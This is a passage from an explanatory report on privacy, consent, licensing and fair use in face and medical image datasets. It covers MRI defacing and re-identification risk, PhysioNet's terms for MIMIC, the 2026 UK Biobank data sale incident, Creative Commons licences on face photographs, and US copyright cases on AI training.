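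This is good evidence that general image collections rarely need recognisable faces, but it doesn't show that blurring faces makes people anonymous. Yang and colleagues warn that blurring offers no formal guarantee, since height and clothing can still identify someone.

The curators of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links, followed this example and used an automatic detector to find faces to blur. *DataComp* (2023) reports that the blurring made little difference to model performance. The collection was too large for anyone to check the results by hand, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

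CommonPool's software downloads each original picture and then blurs the faces on the user's side, where the user can switch the blurring off. The released table lists the position of every detected face so that the software can blur it, but this also makes it easier for anyone to extract the faces.

### Faces in head scans

An MRI scan of the head records the skin as well as the brain, so software can render the patient's face from it. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*, did this for 182 people at the Mayo Clinic. They made 81 renderings of each scan, varying the angle and lighting, and compared them with iPad photographs. The best free software matched 58% to 59% of people to the right scan. Microsoft's commercial service had reached up to 98% in earlier work, but Microsoft has since restricted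 access.

HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule requires hospitals to remove full-face photographs and "any comparable images", but US law is unclear on whether a head scan counts as a comparable image. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* records a discussion of this question.

Researchers can protect participants by defacing head scans, which means removing, blurring or replacing the face. *Balancing privacy and performance* describes a program called mri_reface, which replaces the real face with an average one fitted to each head. A large US Alzheimer's study chose this program after reviewing 11 techniques and testing four on 183 scans. According to *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4*, all four had only small effects on brain measurements, and mri_reface was preferable mainly because it never altered the image of the brain.

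Defacing works well against human viewers. In *Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts*, nine people matched 65% of faces rendered from original scans to the right photographs, but only 4% to 14% after defacing.

The risk that software will identify someone from a defaced scan depends heavily on how many people the scan could belong to. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which software picked the right person 9.6% of the time from 157 candidates, 0.8% from 6,500 and 0.03% from 865,000. These rates are all far better than guessing, but the last is too low to be much use to an attacker. People are most at risk when their neighbours or employers know that they took part in a particular study, because the list of candidates is then short.

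Pernet and colleagues rated 34 kinds of brain data and classed only unaltered MRI and CT scans of the head as identifiable. They recommend removing the face rather than blurring it, because software may be able to reverse a blur. Their ratings do not cover patients with visible abnormalities of the skull or brain, who may be recognisable even with the face removed.

The brain is also distinctive. Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, removed everything except the brain and could still link scans of the same person across datasets by comparing the images directly. Some researchers share embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes from each scan) instead of scans, but these can also be linked. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*,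 correctly linked up to 99% of embeddings to another scan of the same patient in a dataset of 69 people.

To identify someone this way, an attacker needs another brain scan of that person with a name attached, which few people outside hospitals have. Pernet and colleagues therefore consider the practical risk very low. The risk would be higher for someone who also took part in an older study that released scans with faces intact, because an attacker could link the two scans and recover the face.

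### Pictures taken without consent

Wei and colleagues tested privacy methods on face pictures from the web, and they acknowledge that the original curators did not get individual consent. The publishers of two of the source datasets have since withdrawn them. Wei and colleagues released file names and scripts rather than pictures, so anyone repeating the test needs copies of the original datasets.

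De-identifying these pictures would not supply the missing consent, and it could make the problem harder to fix later. A team that has replaced a woman's face and deleted her name may no longer be able to contact her for permission, or find her picture if she asks to have it removed. Sony can honour withdrawals from FHIBE partly because it can still work out who is in each picture. A curator who plans to ask for consent should do so before de-identifying the pictures.

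## Licences and data use agreements

A curator who cannot fully hide people's identities can still use licences, contracts and locked computing platforms to limit who receives a dataset and what recipients may do with it. These tools differ in who promises what to whom.

### Who grants what to whom

With an open licence, a rights holder gives everyone permission in advance to use a work. A photographer who puts a Creative Commons licence on a picture lets anyone copy it without asking, as long as they follow the licence's conditions. The letters in the licence's name show those conditions. BY requires credit, NC bars commercial use, ND bars sharing altered versions, and SA requires people to share altered versions under the same licence. CC BY requires only credit, so a company can use a CC BY picture in a product it sells.

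Research-only terms allow fewer uses. Curators often give the files to anyone who accepts such terms, without checking who they are. With credentialed access, the curator or host checks each person's identity and training before releasing the files. With a secure platform, the curator keeps the files and lets approved researchers analyse them on the platform.

| Instrument | Who grants access | Who receives it | What they may do | Who ends up with the files |
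|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence, such as CC BY | The rights holder | Anyone | Copy, alter and share the work, even for profit, with credit | Anyone |
| Research-only terms, such as JAFFE's | The curator | People who accept the terms | Non-commercial research, without passing the files on | Each recipient |
| Credentialed access, as with MIMIC | The host, for the curator | A trained person who signs an agreement | Scientific research, without sharing the files | Each approved person |
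| Material transfer agreement with downloads, as with UK Biobank until 2024 | The curator | An institution, for its registered researchers | One approved project, after which they delete the files | Each institution |
| Secure platform, as with Foresight | The organisation that controls the data | Approved researchers | Analyse the data on the platform and take out results that staff have checked | Only the organisation |

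None of these licences or agreements requires the data subject to grant anything. A data use agreement can still protect data subjects, for example by forbidding recipients to identify them, but data subjects do not sign it and usually have to rely on the curator to enforce it.

Curators of medical datasets use contracts partly because copyright gives them little control. US copyright law does not protect facts, such as a patient's blood pressure. A contract can restrict how facts are used, but it binds only the people or institutions that agreed to it. Someone who finds a leaked copy is not bound by the contract, although privacy or criminal law may still apply to them.

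### PhysioNet's terms for MIMIC

Researchers get MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV, through PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The curators had already de-identified the records, but PhysioNet still controls access to them. A researcher who wants the data goes through four steps:

1. They open an account and give their identity, their affiliation and the name of someone who can vouch for them, which PhysioNet checks.
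2. They take an online course on research with human data and submit the certificate.
3. They sign the data use agreement for the dataset they want.
4. They download the files or work with them through a cloud service.

Each member of a research team must sign PhysioNet's data use agreement separately. They promise not to try to identify anyone, not to share access, to keep the files secure and to use them only for scientific research. They must also tell PhysioNet if they find a detail that could identify a patient. These reports are useful because de-identification software doesn't catch every name in clinical notes, and thousands of readers may notice the ones it misses.

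#### Sending records to outside language models

Under PhysioNet's guidance, sending MIMIC records to a company's language model counts as sharing them with a third party. Researchers therefore may not paste a note into ChatGPT or send it through OpenAI's ordinary API, because OpenAI would receive a copy, which it might store or let staff read when checking for misuse.

PhysioNet has suggested services that handle data under stricter terms, such as Microsoft's Azure version of OpenAI's models with human review switched off. Whether the agreement permits a model may therefore depend on the service used to access it. A researcher can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on their own computer.

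#### Datasets made from MIMIC

PhysioNet asks researchers to treat datasets and models derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share them through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original records. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the agreement and the training required for access by downloading someone else's edited copy.

The rule makes benchmarks harder to use. A team that wants to check a published result has to apply for access first, which can take days or weeks, and cannot send the questions to just any commercial model. PhysioNet offers an open sample of 100 patients for people who only want to try out the format. The delay seems justified when a derived file still contains a real patient's history.

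PhysAssistBench, a test of how well language models assist doctors, is such a case. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned MIMIC-IV records into 324 simulated consultations of four turns each. The model under test answers a doctor's requests, looks up information in the patient's record and questions a simulated patient. Software wrote the patient's replies using records from the same hospital admission.

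The researchers dropped any scenario that the record did not support instead of inventing facts to make it work. This makes the test more realistic, but it also means the laboratory values and prescriptions belong to real people. Du and colleagues describe their dataset and code as publicly available, but they keep the files derived from patients under PhysioNet's terms. Anyone can therefore learn how the benchmark works, but has to get credentials before using the records. Testing a commercial model on the benchmark also means sending it those records, so PhysioNet's rules on outside services apply again.

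#### Conflicting terms for MIMIC-SR-ICD11

In *MIMIC-SR-ICD11*, Wu, Wang and Rus (2025) also started from MIMIC-IV. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to rewrite discharge notes as if patients were describing their own symptoms, then paired each account with a diagnosis. They wanted to train models on the kind of description a patient might type into an online service before seeing a doctor.

The paper restricts the generated accounts to non-commercial research use, but it also gives their licence as CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use. If a start-up trained a paid product on the accounts, it could cite the licence in its defence, and the researchers could cite the restriction against it. CC BY-NC would have matched the non-commercial restriction. The researchers cannot easily correct the mistake later, because a Creative Commons licence is irrevocable for people who have already received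 the work under it and kept to its conditions.

Even CC BY-NC would conflict with the terms on the source data, because it lets anyone share the files for non-commercial purposes, while PhysioNet's agreement forbids researchers to share them. Wu and colleagues obtained the notes under credentialed access, so they had no right to let the public share them.

PhysioNet's request to treat derived data as sensitive is reasonable here, although the accounts are arguably new text and contain no MIMIC notes. The model was told to leave out examination findings, test results and doctors' opinions, which removes a lot of detail, but each account still follows one patient's symptoms. Sarkar and colleagues also found that synthetic notes nearly as useful as real ones carried similar privacy risks.

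It is also unclear whether the researchers complied with PhysioNet's terms when they made the accounts. Their paper links to OpenAI's own API. Sending the notes there directly would have given a third party access, which PhysioNet forbids, but the researchers may have complied if they used a service with suitable terms.

The paper's conclusion calls the accounts "patient-authored", although a language model wrote them from clinicians' notes. Someone who saw that phrase next to an open licence could easily believe that patients had written about their illnesses and agreed to have their accounts published.

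### UK Biobank data for sale

UK Biobank's half a million volunteers agreed to let researchers around the world use their data for health research in the public interest. A researcher's institution signs a material transfer agreement with UK Biobank rather than with the volunteers. The agreement usually lasts three years, and UK Biobank does not negotiate its terms. The institution may use the data only for the approved project and may not sell them or pass them on. It must delete any downloaded data when the project ends.

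On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. In June, UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's report on the incident. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

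#### The three listings

One seller advertised records of all 500,000 UK Biobank participants, including diagnosis codes. UK Biobank's staff posed as a buyer and obtained screenshots. They compared these with their own records and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login details to export the data.

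Staff traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher gave a similar explanation. A temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

A screenshot in the remaining listing showed participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital contacted the seller and obtained details of the dataset, which matched data issued to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has yet explained how the Beijing project's codes got into the listing.

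UK Biobank could trace the leaked data because the codes in each sample matched a particular project. Such codes are a useful safeguard for any curator because they show which recipient to question, though not who leaked the data or how.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The minister told Parliament that Alibaba did not believe there had been any purchases either (Murray, 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). But the committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on the institutions' accounts and had little opportunity to check them. It also does not know what motivated the sellers.

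Selling the data was a serious breach of the material transfer agreement, and UK Biobank banned the hospitals it had linked to the listings. But the agreement was with the institutions, and according to them, the people who exported the data in two of the cases were not registered researchers. A ban punishes a hospital for failing to control access, but it also punishes the honest researchers who work there. The Information Commissioner's Office is separately investigating whether a third party committed a crime, which could cover a seller who had signed no agreement.

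Murray stressed that participants had explicitly consented to sharing their records with researchers worldwide. That consent covered the hospitals' approved projects but not the sale of the records on a shopping website, which participants had no reason to expect.

#### How the data left the platform

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download de-identified data to their own computers. In 2021 it opened an online platform to all researchers, mainly because its genome data were too large to download, but it still allowed downloads of most other data. In 2024 it made the platform the default and marked its data files there as non-downloadable.

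Researchers still needed to take out their results, such as averages and charts for a journal article, so the platform let them download files they had created themselves. Nothing checked whether these files contained individual participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the listings altered the data and exported them this way, which its rules forbade.

UK Biobank follows the Five Safes, a framework for assessing whether data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. It had interpreted "safe outputs" as reviewing researchers' publications. This review could not have caught the exports, because someone who wants to sell a table of patient data does not publish it. Logins identified the registered researcher, but not necessarily the person using the account.

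The weakness was known beforehand. In 2025, UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed that the platform would not provide GP records until it had a system for checking outputs, which UK Biobank was already buying. A month before the listings came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) criticised "Safeguards promised in theory" that were "undermined in practice". The exports support this criticism.

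The delay arose because UK Biobank chose to develop an automated system, having estimated that checking every file by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff. But it could have limited downloads in the meantime, as it later decided to do. An independent expert advising the committee also noted that UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings, and that it might never have found them without the anonymous email.

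#### Copies outside the platform

Closing the platform does not affect data that researchers have already downloaded. Before the 2024 change, UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data. About 700 institutions whose agreements have expired have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Some may have deleted the data and ignored the paperwork, but UK Biobank cannot tell which. About 200 institutions have exemptions that let them keep downloading, partly because medical imaging researchers said the platform lacked the tools they needed.

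In April 2026, roughly 1,200 UK Biobank projects were still entitled to hold downloaded data, and the last of them will end by April 2027. UK Biobank's committee recommends moving projects onto the platform and auditing whether they have deleted their copies, which the agreement permits. An audit can find a forgotten copy on a university server but is much less likely to find one that someone has hidden.

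Researchers have also exposed data by accident. Journals often require them to publish their code, and some uploaded participants' records along with it to public sites such as GitHub. In March 2026, after *The Guardian* reported on this, UK Biobank told participants that it had no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified". It now treats such uploads as a material breach of the agreement.

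By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing because of the incident. The rest were not necessarily content, since withdrawing could no longer undo the leak. The committee found that slow communication was the main cause of dissatisfaction, as many participants learned of the listings from the news.

#### Re-identification and trained models

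UK Biobank removes names, exact birth dates, hospitals and rare occupations, and it usually gives locations only to the nearest kilometre. It says it knows of no case in which anyone identified a participant without that participant's help, and expresses this as fewer than one in 500,000 over 14 years.

That figure includes only the cases UK Biobank knows about, and someone who identified a participant would have little reason to report it. A relative or former colleague may know the same dates and diagnoses that a participant would supply, so the exception for participants who helped is less reassuring than it sounds.

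The committee was more cautious. It found a lack of "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" about re-identification and recommended commissioning outside research. It wants the research to cover the latest AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and Mythos, as well as rare diseases, remote postcodes and participants' social media posts. This is sensible because AI agents have cheaply matched interview transcripts to named scientists.

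The committee also warns of a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on the data to reproduce participants' records. It did not test this, and published attempts to extract clinical text from models have had mixed results. If it is possible, a researcher could leave every data file on the platform and still take records out inside a model. A system that checks outputs for tables of participants would not catch this, so UK Biobank would need separate tests for trained models. A duty to delete the data would also give little protection if the researcher could keep a model that had memorised them.

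#### Access since April

UK Biobank suspended the platform on 23 April at the government's request and emailed more than 28,000 researchers. It initially expected to reopen the platform in early May. Researchers reported missed or threatened thesis deadlines and worried about the timelines of funded projects, though they generally accepted that the closure was necessary.

UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, announced a phased reopening from September and a six-month extension for all projects (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). At first, researchers will not be able to download any results. UK Biobank will then check a limited number of files by hand and aims to have an automated system by early 2027. It will readmit only researchers and institutions that have completed their training and reports and confirmed that they deleted data from finished projects. This requirement gives the 700 institutions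 a much stronger reason to reply than a reminder did.

The platform did not reopen in September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that by 22 October an outside security firm had confirmed that the platform met security requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health records. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening. UK Biobank says it is not accepting applications for new projects but hopes to resume in late 2026.

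The Department of Health and Social Care has since issued guidance for other organisations, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The guidance also centres on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). The framework is useful, but UK Biobank was already using it when the data leaked, so its effectiveness depends largely on how strictly an organisation applies it.

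### Creative Commons licences on photographs of people

UK Biobank's agreement was partly meant to protect its participants, whereas a Creative Commons licence on a photograph covers the photographer's rights. The people in the picture may not know the licence exists.

Many face datasets rely on these licences. In *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem* (2022), Harvey traces several of them to YFCC100M, a list of about 100 million openly licensed photos and videos on Flickr. Yahoo and its partners released the list in 2014 and described it as "free and legal to use", which other researchers repeated. The description was misleading even about copyright, because most of Flickr's open licences carry conditions. Harvey reports that in February 2022, about 302 million of the 478 million openly licensed or public domain items on Flickr (63%) barred commercial use.

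#### MegaFace

In 2016, University of Washington researchers published MegaFace, a dataset of more than three million face pictures taken from YFCC100M. Developers used it to compare face recognition systems in a public contest. Harvey found that 69% of the images had licences that barred commercial use. According to a *New York Times* investigation, projects for companies, armed forces and police nevertheless used the dataset.

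A photographer who chose a non-commercial licence could reasonably object to this. A company might answer that entering a research contest is not commercial use, or that it did not need the photographer's permission. Whether it needed permission depends partly on fair use.

Complying with a photo's licence does not mean that the people pictured have consented. Suppose a guest takes a photo at a wedding and posts it on Flickr under a non-commercial licence. A university that credits the guest and uses the photo only for research complies with the licence, but the bride has not agreed to let anyone compute a template of her face. If the guest had chosen CC BY, a company could have used the photo too, and the bride would have had no more say. Few people who chose a licence on Flickr before 2014 would have thought about face recognition.

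#### Diversity in Faces

In 2019, IBM released its Diversity in Faces dataset to give researchers a more varied set of faces, because recognition systems were less accurate for some groups. The company took about a million pictures from YFCC100M and added labels such as estimated age and facial measurements.

The aim of Diversity in Faces did not replace consent, and measuring people's faces made the lack of consent more serious. Someone who lets a friend post a holiday picture may not mind strangers seeing it but may object to a company measuring the distance between their eyes. Brett Gaylor, a Canadian filmmaker, found his honeymoon photos in both MegaFace and Diversity in Faces and made a film about it. People also sued IBM under biometric privacy law, which protects different interests from copyright.

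Creative Commons responded to the news about IBM with a March 2019 statement explaining that its licences exist to remove copyright restrictions. If a use needs copyright permission, the licence grants it on the stated conditions, even when the technology is new. The organisation said that privacy, research ethics and surveillance were matters for public policy. The statement describes the licences correctly, but it does not help people whose pictures were easier to collect because of them.

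The current version of the licences, 4.0, explicitly does not license privacy or publicity rights. The person granting the licence does agree not to assert their own such rights, as far as necessary for others to use the work as the licence allows. This matters mainly for selfies, where a developer could argue that the photographer has given up any objection. The argument is weak, because a person can copy and share a picture without measuring the face in it. The argument does not work at all for anyone else in the picture.

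#### Credit and privacy

Most Creative Commons licences require credit, but dataset curators often omit it. COCO, a collection of Flickr images for teaching software to detect objects, includes about 57,000 openly licensed pictures of people. More than 99% of their licences require credit, but Harvey found that the dataset included none.

Adding the credits would also create a privacy problem, though Harvey overstates it in arguing that a face dataset has to break either the licence, by leaving out names, or biometric privacy law, by including them. The credit goes to the photographer, who is often not the person pictured, and a licence may allow a pseudonym or a link. But in some cases a curator can't credit the photographer without making the people in the picture easier to find. The photographer of a selfie is also its subject, and a link to a family's account may reveal everyone in the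 picture.

### Releasing only links

YFCC100M is a 12.5-gigabyte text file that lists each item's web address and details such as its licence, date, tags and username, and sometimes where it was taken. The file contains no photographs, so users download them from Flickr themselves.

Publishing links instead of photographs mainly changes who makes and distributes the copies. The curator does not hand out the photographs, so a rights holder has less reason to complain about the release. Each user has to make their own copy and needs a licence or a legal defence for it. The curator may also have copied the photographs to sort or label them, and publishing links afterwards does not undo that copying.

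As with PubFig, deleting the original photo keeps later users of the list from downloading it. A photographer can also change the licence, but the list will still show the old one, so a careful user should check the photo's page too.

The people in the pictures gain less because, as with FaceScrub, the links can lead a stranger to details that a cropped face would not reveal. The list itself also contains personal details, and a username, a date and a location may be enough to work out who was at a family gathering.

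Releasing links also makes it hard to control later uses. The curator of a public list does not know who downloads the pictures, and so cannot enforce research-only terms or tell users that someone has withdrawn. Other curators can turn the links back into files. The MegaFace team collected faces through YFCC100M, and other researchers then made two smaller face datasets, DiveFace and TinyFace, from MegaFace. By then, deleting the original photo from Flickr would not have removed the copies in these datasets.

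## Fair use as a defence of scraped face images

A curator who has no licence for the photographs in a face dataset can still argue fair use under US copyright law. This can be a good defence against photographers' claims, but its strength depends heavily on whether the curator releases pictures, links or only a trained model.

### The curators' argument

Dulhanty and Wong note that the best-known open datasets for training face recognition consist largely of copyrighted pictures of celebrities. Lyons writes that researchers address this copyright barrier by invoking fair use or fair dealing, the narrower doctrine used in Britain and several other countries.

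Curators seldom set out the fair use argument for copying face images. CelebA's curators, for example, state on the download page that the images come from the internet and don't belong to them. They limit the dataset to non-commercial research, but they don't explain why they were free to copy the images.

Some researchers also confuse fair use with licensing. Dulhanty and Wong write that the Creative Commons licence on MegaFace's source photographs "permits the fair use of images, including in this context". Fair use allows some uses of a work without a licence, so someone who follows the licence doesn't need to rely on fair use.

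The fair use argument is that the copies serve a different purpose from the originals. A press agency sells photographs to editors, who publish them for people to look at, while a research team copies them to train software to tell faces apart. The argument also holds that the agency loses little, because no editor would use a folder of cropped faces instead of buying a picture, and that the public gains research that only companies with private collections could otherwise do.

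### The four factors

The US Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education
2. the nature of the original work, such as whether it is factual or creative
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was
4. the effect on the market for the work, including potential markets

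Courts weigh the factors together, but the first and fourth usually matter most. Under the first, judges ask whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character. The law firm Reed Smith compares the doctrine to a safety valve because it allows copying that serves the public even when the rights holder objects. Research is not automatically fair use, and the defendant has to prove the defence.

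### What courts have decided

The leading cases concern search engines, a magazine illustration, books and legal summaries, so curators of face datasets have to argue by analogy.

#### Search thumbnails

Arriba Soft, an early image search engine, downloaded pictures from websites, made small low-resolution copies and deleted the full-size files. Leslie Kelly, a photographer, sued when his work appeared in the results. In Kelly v. Arriba Soft (2003), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the thumbnails were fair use. The court reasoned that Arriba used the photographs to help people find things, while Kelly had made them to be looked at. The thumbnails also couldn't be enlarged into decent prints.

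The same court ruled for Google on this point in Perfect 10 v. Amazon (2007), a dispute over thumbnails of nude models. Perfect 10, which published the originals, also sold small versions for mobile phones, but there was no finding that anyone had used Google's thumbnails instead. The court also held that Google probably did not infringe by linking to the full-size pictures, because other people's computers stored and sent them. Some New York courts have since rejected that reasoning for pictures embedded in web pages.

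These rulings help curators because both companies copied whole photographs for profit and without permission. But a thumbnail links to the website that published the picture, while a face dataset separates the picture from its source. Google's right to show a thumbnail also doesn't extend to someone who downloads the full-size photograph.

#### Warhol's portrait of Prince

Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023) is the closest of these cases in subject matter, because it concerned a photograph of a famous face. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol based a series of portraits on her picture. In 2016 the publisher Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to license one of them for the cover of a magazine about Prince, and Goldsmith received nothing.

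The Supreme Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. Her photograph and Warhol's portrait served much the same purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation was charging for its version. Warhol's new style did not outweigh this. The court considered only the 2016 licence, so the same portrait might still be fair use in a museum or a textbook.

This approach suits a research team, because the team does not use the pictures as illustrations. It is less helpful to a company that later uses the team's dataset, because the company has to justify its own use. It also means that cropping or altering a picture does little, by itself, to strengthen a curator's fair use defence. Prince had no copyright in Goldsmith's photograph, although that photograph and Warhol's portrait both sold because of his face.

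#### Two rulings on books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the use of books to train language models. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, as was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. But he held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library.

Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He warned that such training would often be unlawful, since a model could flood the market with competing works.

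Chhabria's warning hardly applies to a face recogniser, which outputs a comparison, not pictures. It would matter more for an image generator trained on the same photographs. Alsup's distinction between training on copies and keeping them is a bigger problem for curators, because a dataset is itself a stored library of copies. Most pictures found by image search come from public websites rather than pirate sites, but some were reposted without permission.

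#### ROSS Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, became the first US appeals court to rule on copying for AI training. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions in them from headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes.

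In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and ruled against ROSS over 2,243 headnotes. ROSS had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court accepted training as an intermediate step that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions. ROSS used headnotes because they were quicker, but the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

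ROSS is in one way the closest precedent for face recognition, because neither system generates new works. Unlike Westlaw, however, a press agency sells pictures, and a face recogniser does not compete with them. The court's remark about ease is more of a problem for curators, who turned to image search largely because it was fast and cheap. They could reply that ROSS had a free source of the same law, while there is no equally good free source of varied pictures of the same actors.

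The court also noted in a footnote that ROSS had tried to access Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. The judges wrote that this counted against ROSS to the extent that good faith matters to fair use. A curator who evades a website's block on automated downloading could face the same criticism.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court carefully distinguished generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning soon. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

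A few months earlier, the Third Circuit had sided with UpCodes, a website that posts building standards for free once governments have adopted them as law. The court refused to order UpCodes to take the standards down because the site was likely to win on fair use. The Third Circuit is therefore not generally hostile to the defence. ROSS, however, had copied a competitor's summaries of law that was already free.

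### 100,000 press photographs

Suppose a university team types the names of 1,000 actors into an image search engine and downloads 100 press photographs of each. Photo agencies own most of the pictures, and the team has no licence. The team crops the faces and trains a face recognition model on them. It can then release the pictures, a list of names and links, or only the model.

All three options begin with the same 100,000 copies on the team's computers, so even a team that releases only a model needs a defence for making them. The table shows roughly how a US court would decide each factor.

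| Factor | Pictures released | Links released | Only the model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mixed, since users can do anything with the pictures | Favours the team; each user needs a separate defence | Favours the team, but less so if it sells the model |
| Nature of the work | Slightly against the team | Slightly against the team | Slightly against the team |
| Amount used | Against the team | Roughly neutral | Roughly neutral |
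| Market | Against the team, especially for full-size pictures | Uncertain | Favours the team, unless lost training fees count |
| Overall | Weak defence | Reasonable defence for the team | Strongest defence |

#### Purpose

A research team that scrapes face photographs can argue that it uses them without profit and only to measure faces, a purpose for which no agency sells pictures. This is a good defence of the team's own copying. If the team releases the pictures, it also has to justify giving copies to strangers, some of whom may just want photographs of actors.

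A research-only condition helps a fair use defence, but may not work in practice. Microsoft attached one to MS-Celeb-1M, but Dulhanty and Wong point out that companies' research divisions used the dataset anyway, and that their findings are hard to separate from product improvements. A company that trains a commercial recogniser on the pictures can't rely on a university's non-profit purpose. Above the Law similarly says of Flickr photographs that the legal position is less clear once a research dataset is used for commercial purposes.

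#### Nature of the work

A picture of an actor on a red carpet records a real event, and the agency has already published it. Both facts favour the team. But the photographer chose the moment, angle and framing, so a court would probably treat the picture as at least partly creative. The form of release does not affect this factor, which rarely decides a case.

#### Amount used

A team that scrapes face images copies each photograph in full. The thumbnail cases allow this if the purpose requires it, and the team can hardly find a face without downloading the photograph that contains it.

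According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the trial judge in ROSS decided this factor in ROSS's favour because he looked at what reached the public, and ROSS's customers saw no headnotes. On that approach, a team that released only a model would have a very strong argument. But the appeals court asked whether ROSS took more than it needed, and decided that it had. ROSS had used less than a tenth of one per cent of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court gave this no weight because each headnote was a complete work. A court that followed this approach might ask the team why it needed 100 pictures of each actor and whether it could have used openly licensed ones.

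#### Market

Full-size pictures in a dataset could replace sales, because an editor or a fan could take them from the dataset instead of buying them. Small crops threaten sales much less. Dulhanty and Wong, for example, used face crops of 112 by 112 pixels, which are of no use to a magazine.

It is harder to decide whether the fee that an agency could have charged for AI training counts as market harm. The trial judge in ROSS counted it, writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", as the law firm Ballard Spahr reports. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count such fees for books. One objection to counting them is that the reasoning is circular, since a team owes the fee only if its copying is not fair use. The reply is that the market is real, because people do pay for face pictures, as Sony AI did for FHIBE.

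If lost licence fees count, their size depends on what the team releases. At a hypothetical price of $1 per picture, the agencies lose $100,000 when the team trains its own model. If 50 laboratories then download the pictures instead of buying them, the loss rises to about $5 million. If the team releases only links, the loss could be the same, but each laboratory would be responsible for the copies it made, and the team would be liable only if it had unlawfully helped them infringe. Releasing the trained model could also reduce sales, because a laboratory that downloads it may not need any photographs. The agencies would have trouble making a strong claim from this, however, because the model contains no viewable pictures.

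#### What the team would risk

If the agencies had registered their photographs in time and won, they could claim statutory damages, which normally start at $750 per work. For 100,000 photographs counted separately, that is $75 million. Under US law, staff of non-profit universities do not owe these damages if they had reasonable grounds to believe their copying was fair use. But this protection covers making copies, so it may not help a team that also distributes them.

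State universities have further protection because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that copyright owners generally cannot sue states for damages. Labeled Faces in the Wild and MegaFace both came from state universities. An agency might decide not to sue even if it had a good claim, so a lack of lawsuits over academic datasets is weak evidence that the copying was fair.

### Levendowski's case against face surveillance companies

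In *Resisting Face Surveillance with Copyright Law*, Levendowski (2022) argues that copying profile pictures for face surveillance is not fair use, although many other kinds of machine learning may be. Her main example is Clearview AI, which copied three billion photographs in less than three years and built a face search tool for 600 police departments. By late 2021 its collection had grown to ten billion.

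Clearview goes further than any of the university team's three options. Its customers upload a picture of someone and receive matching photographs with links to where they appeared, so the company has to keep the scraped photographs and show them to customers, as well as use them to train software.

Ifeoma Ajunwa, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, sets out Levendowski's reasoning on each factor:

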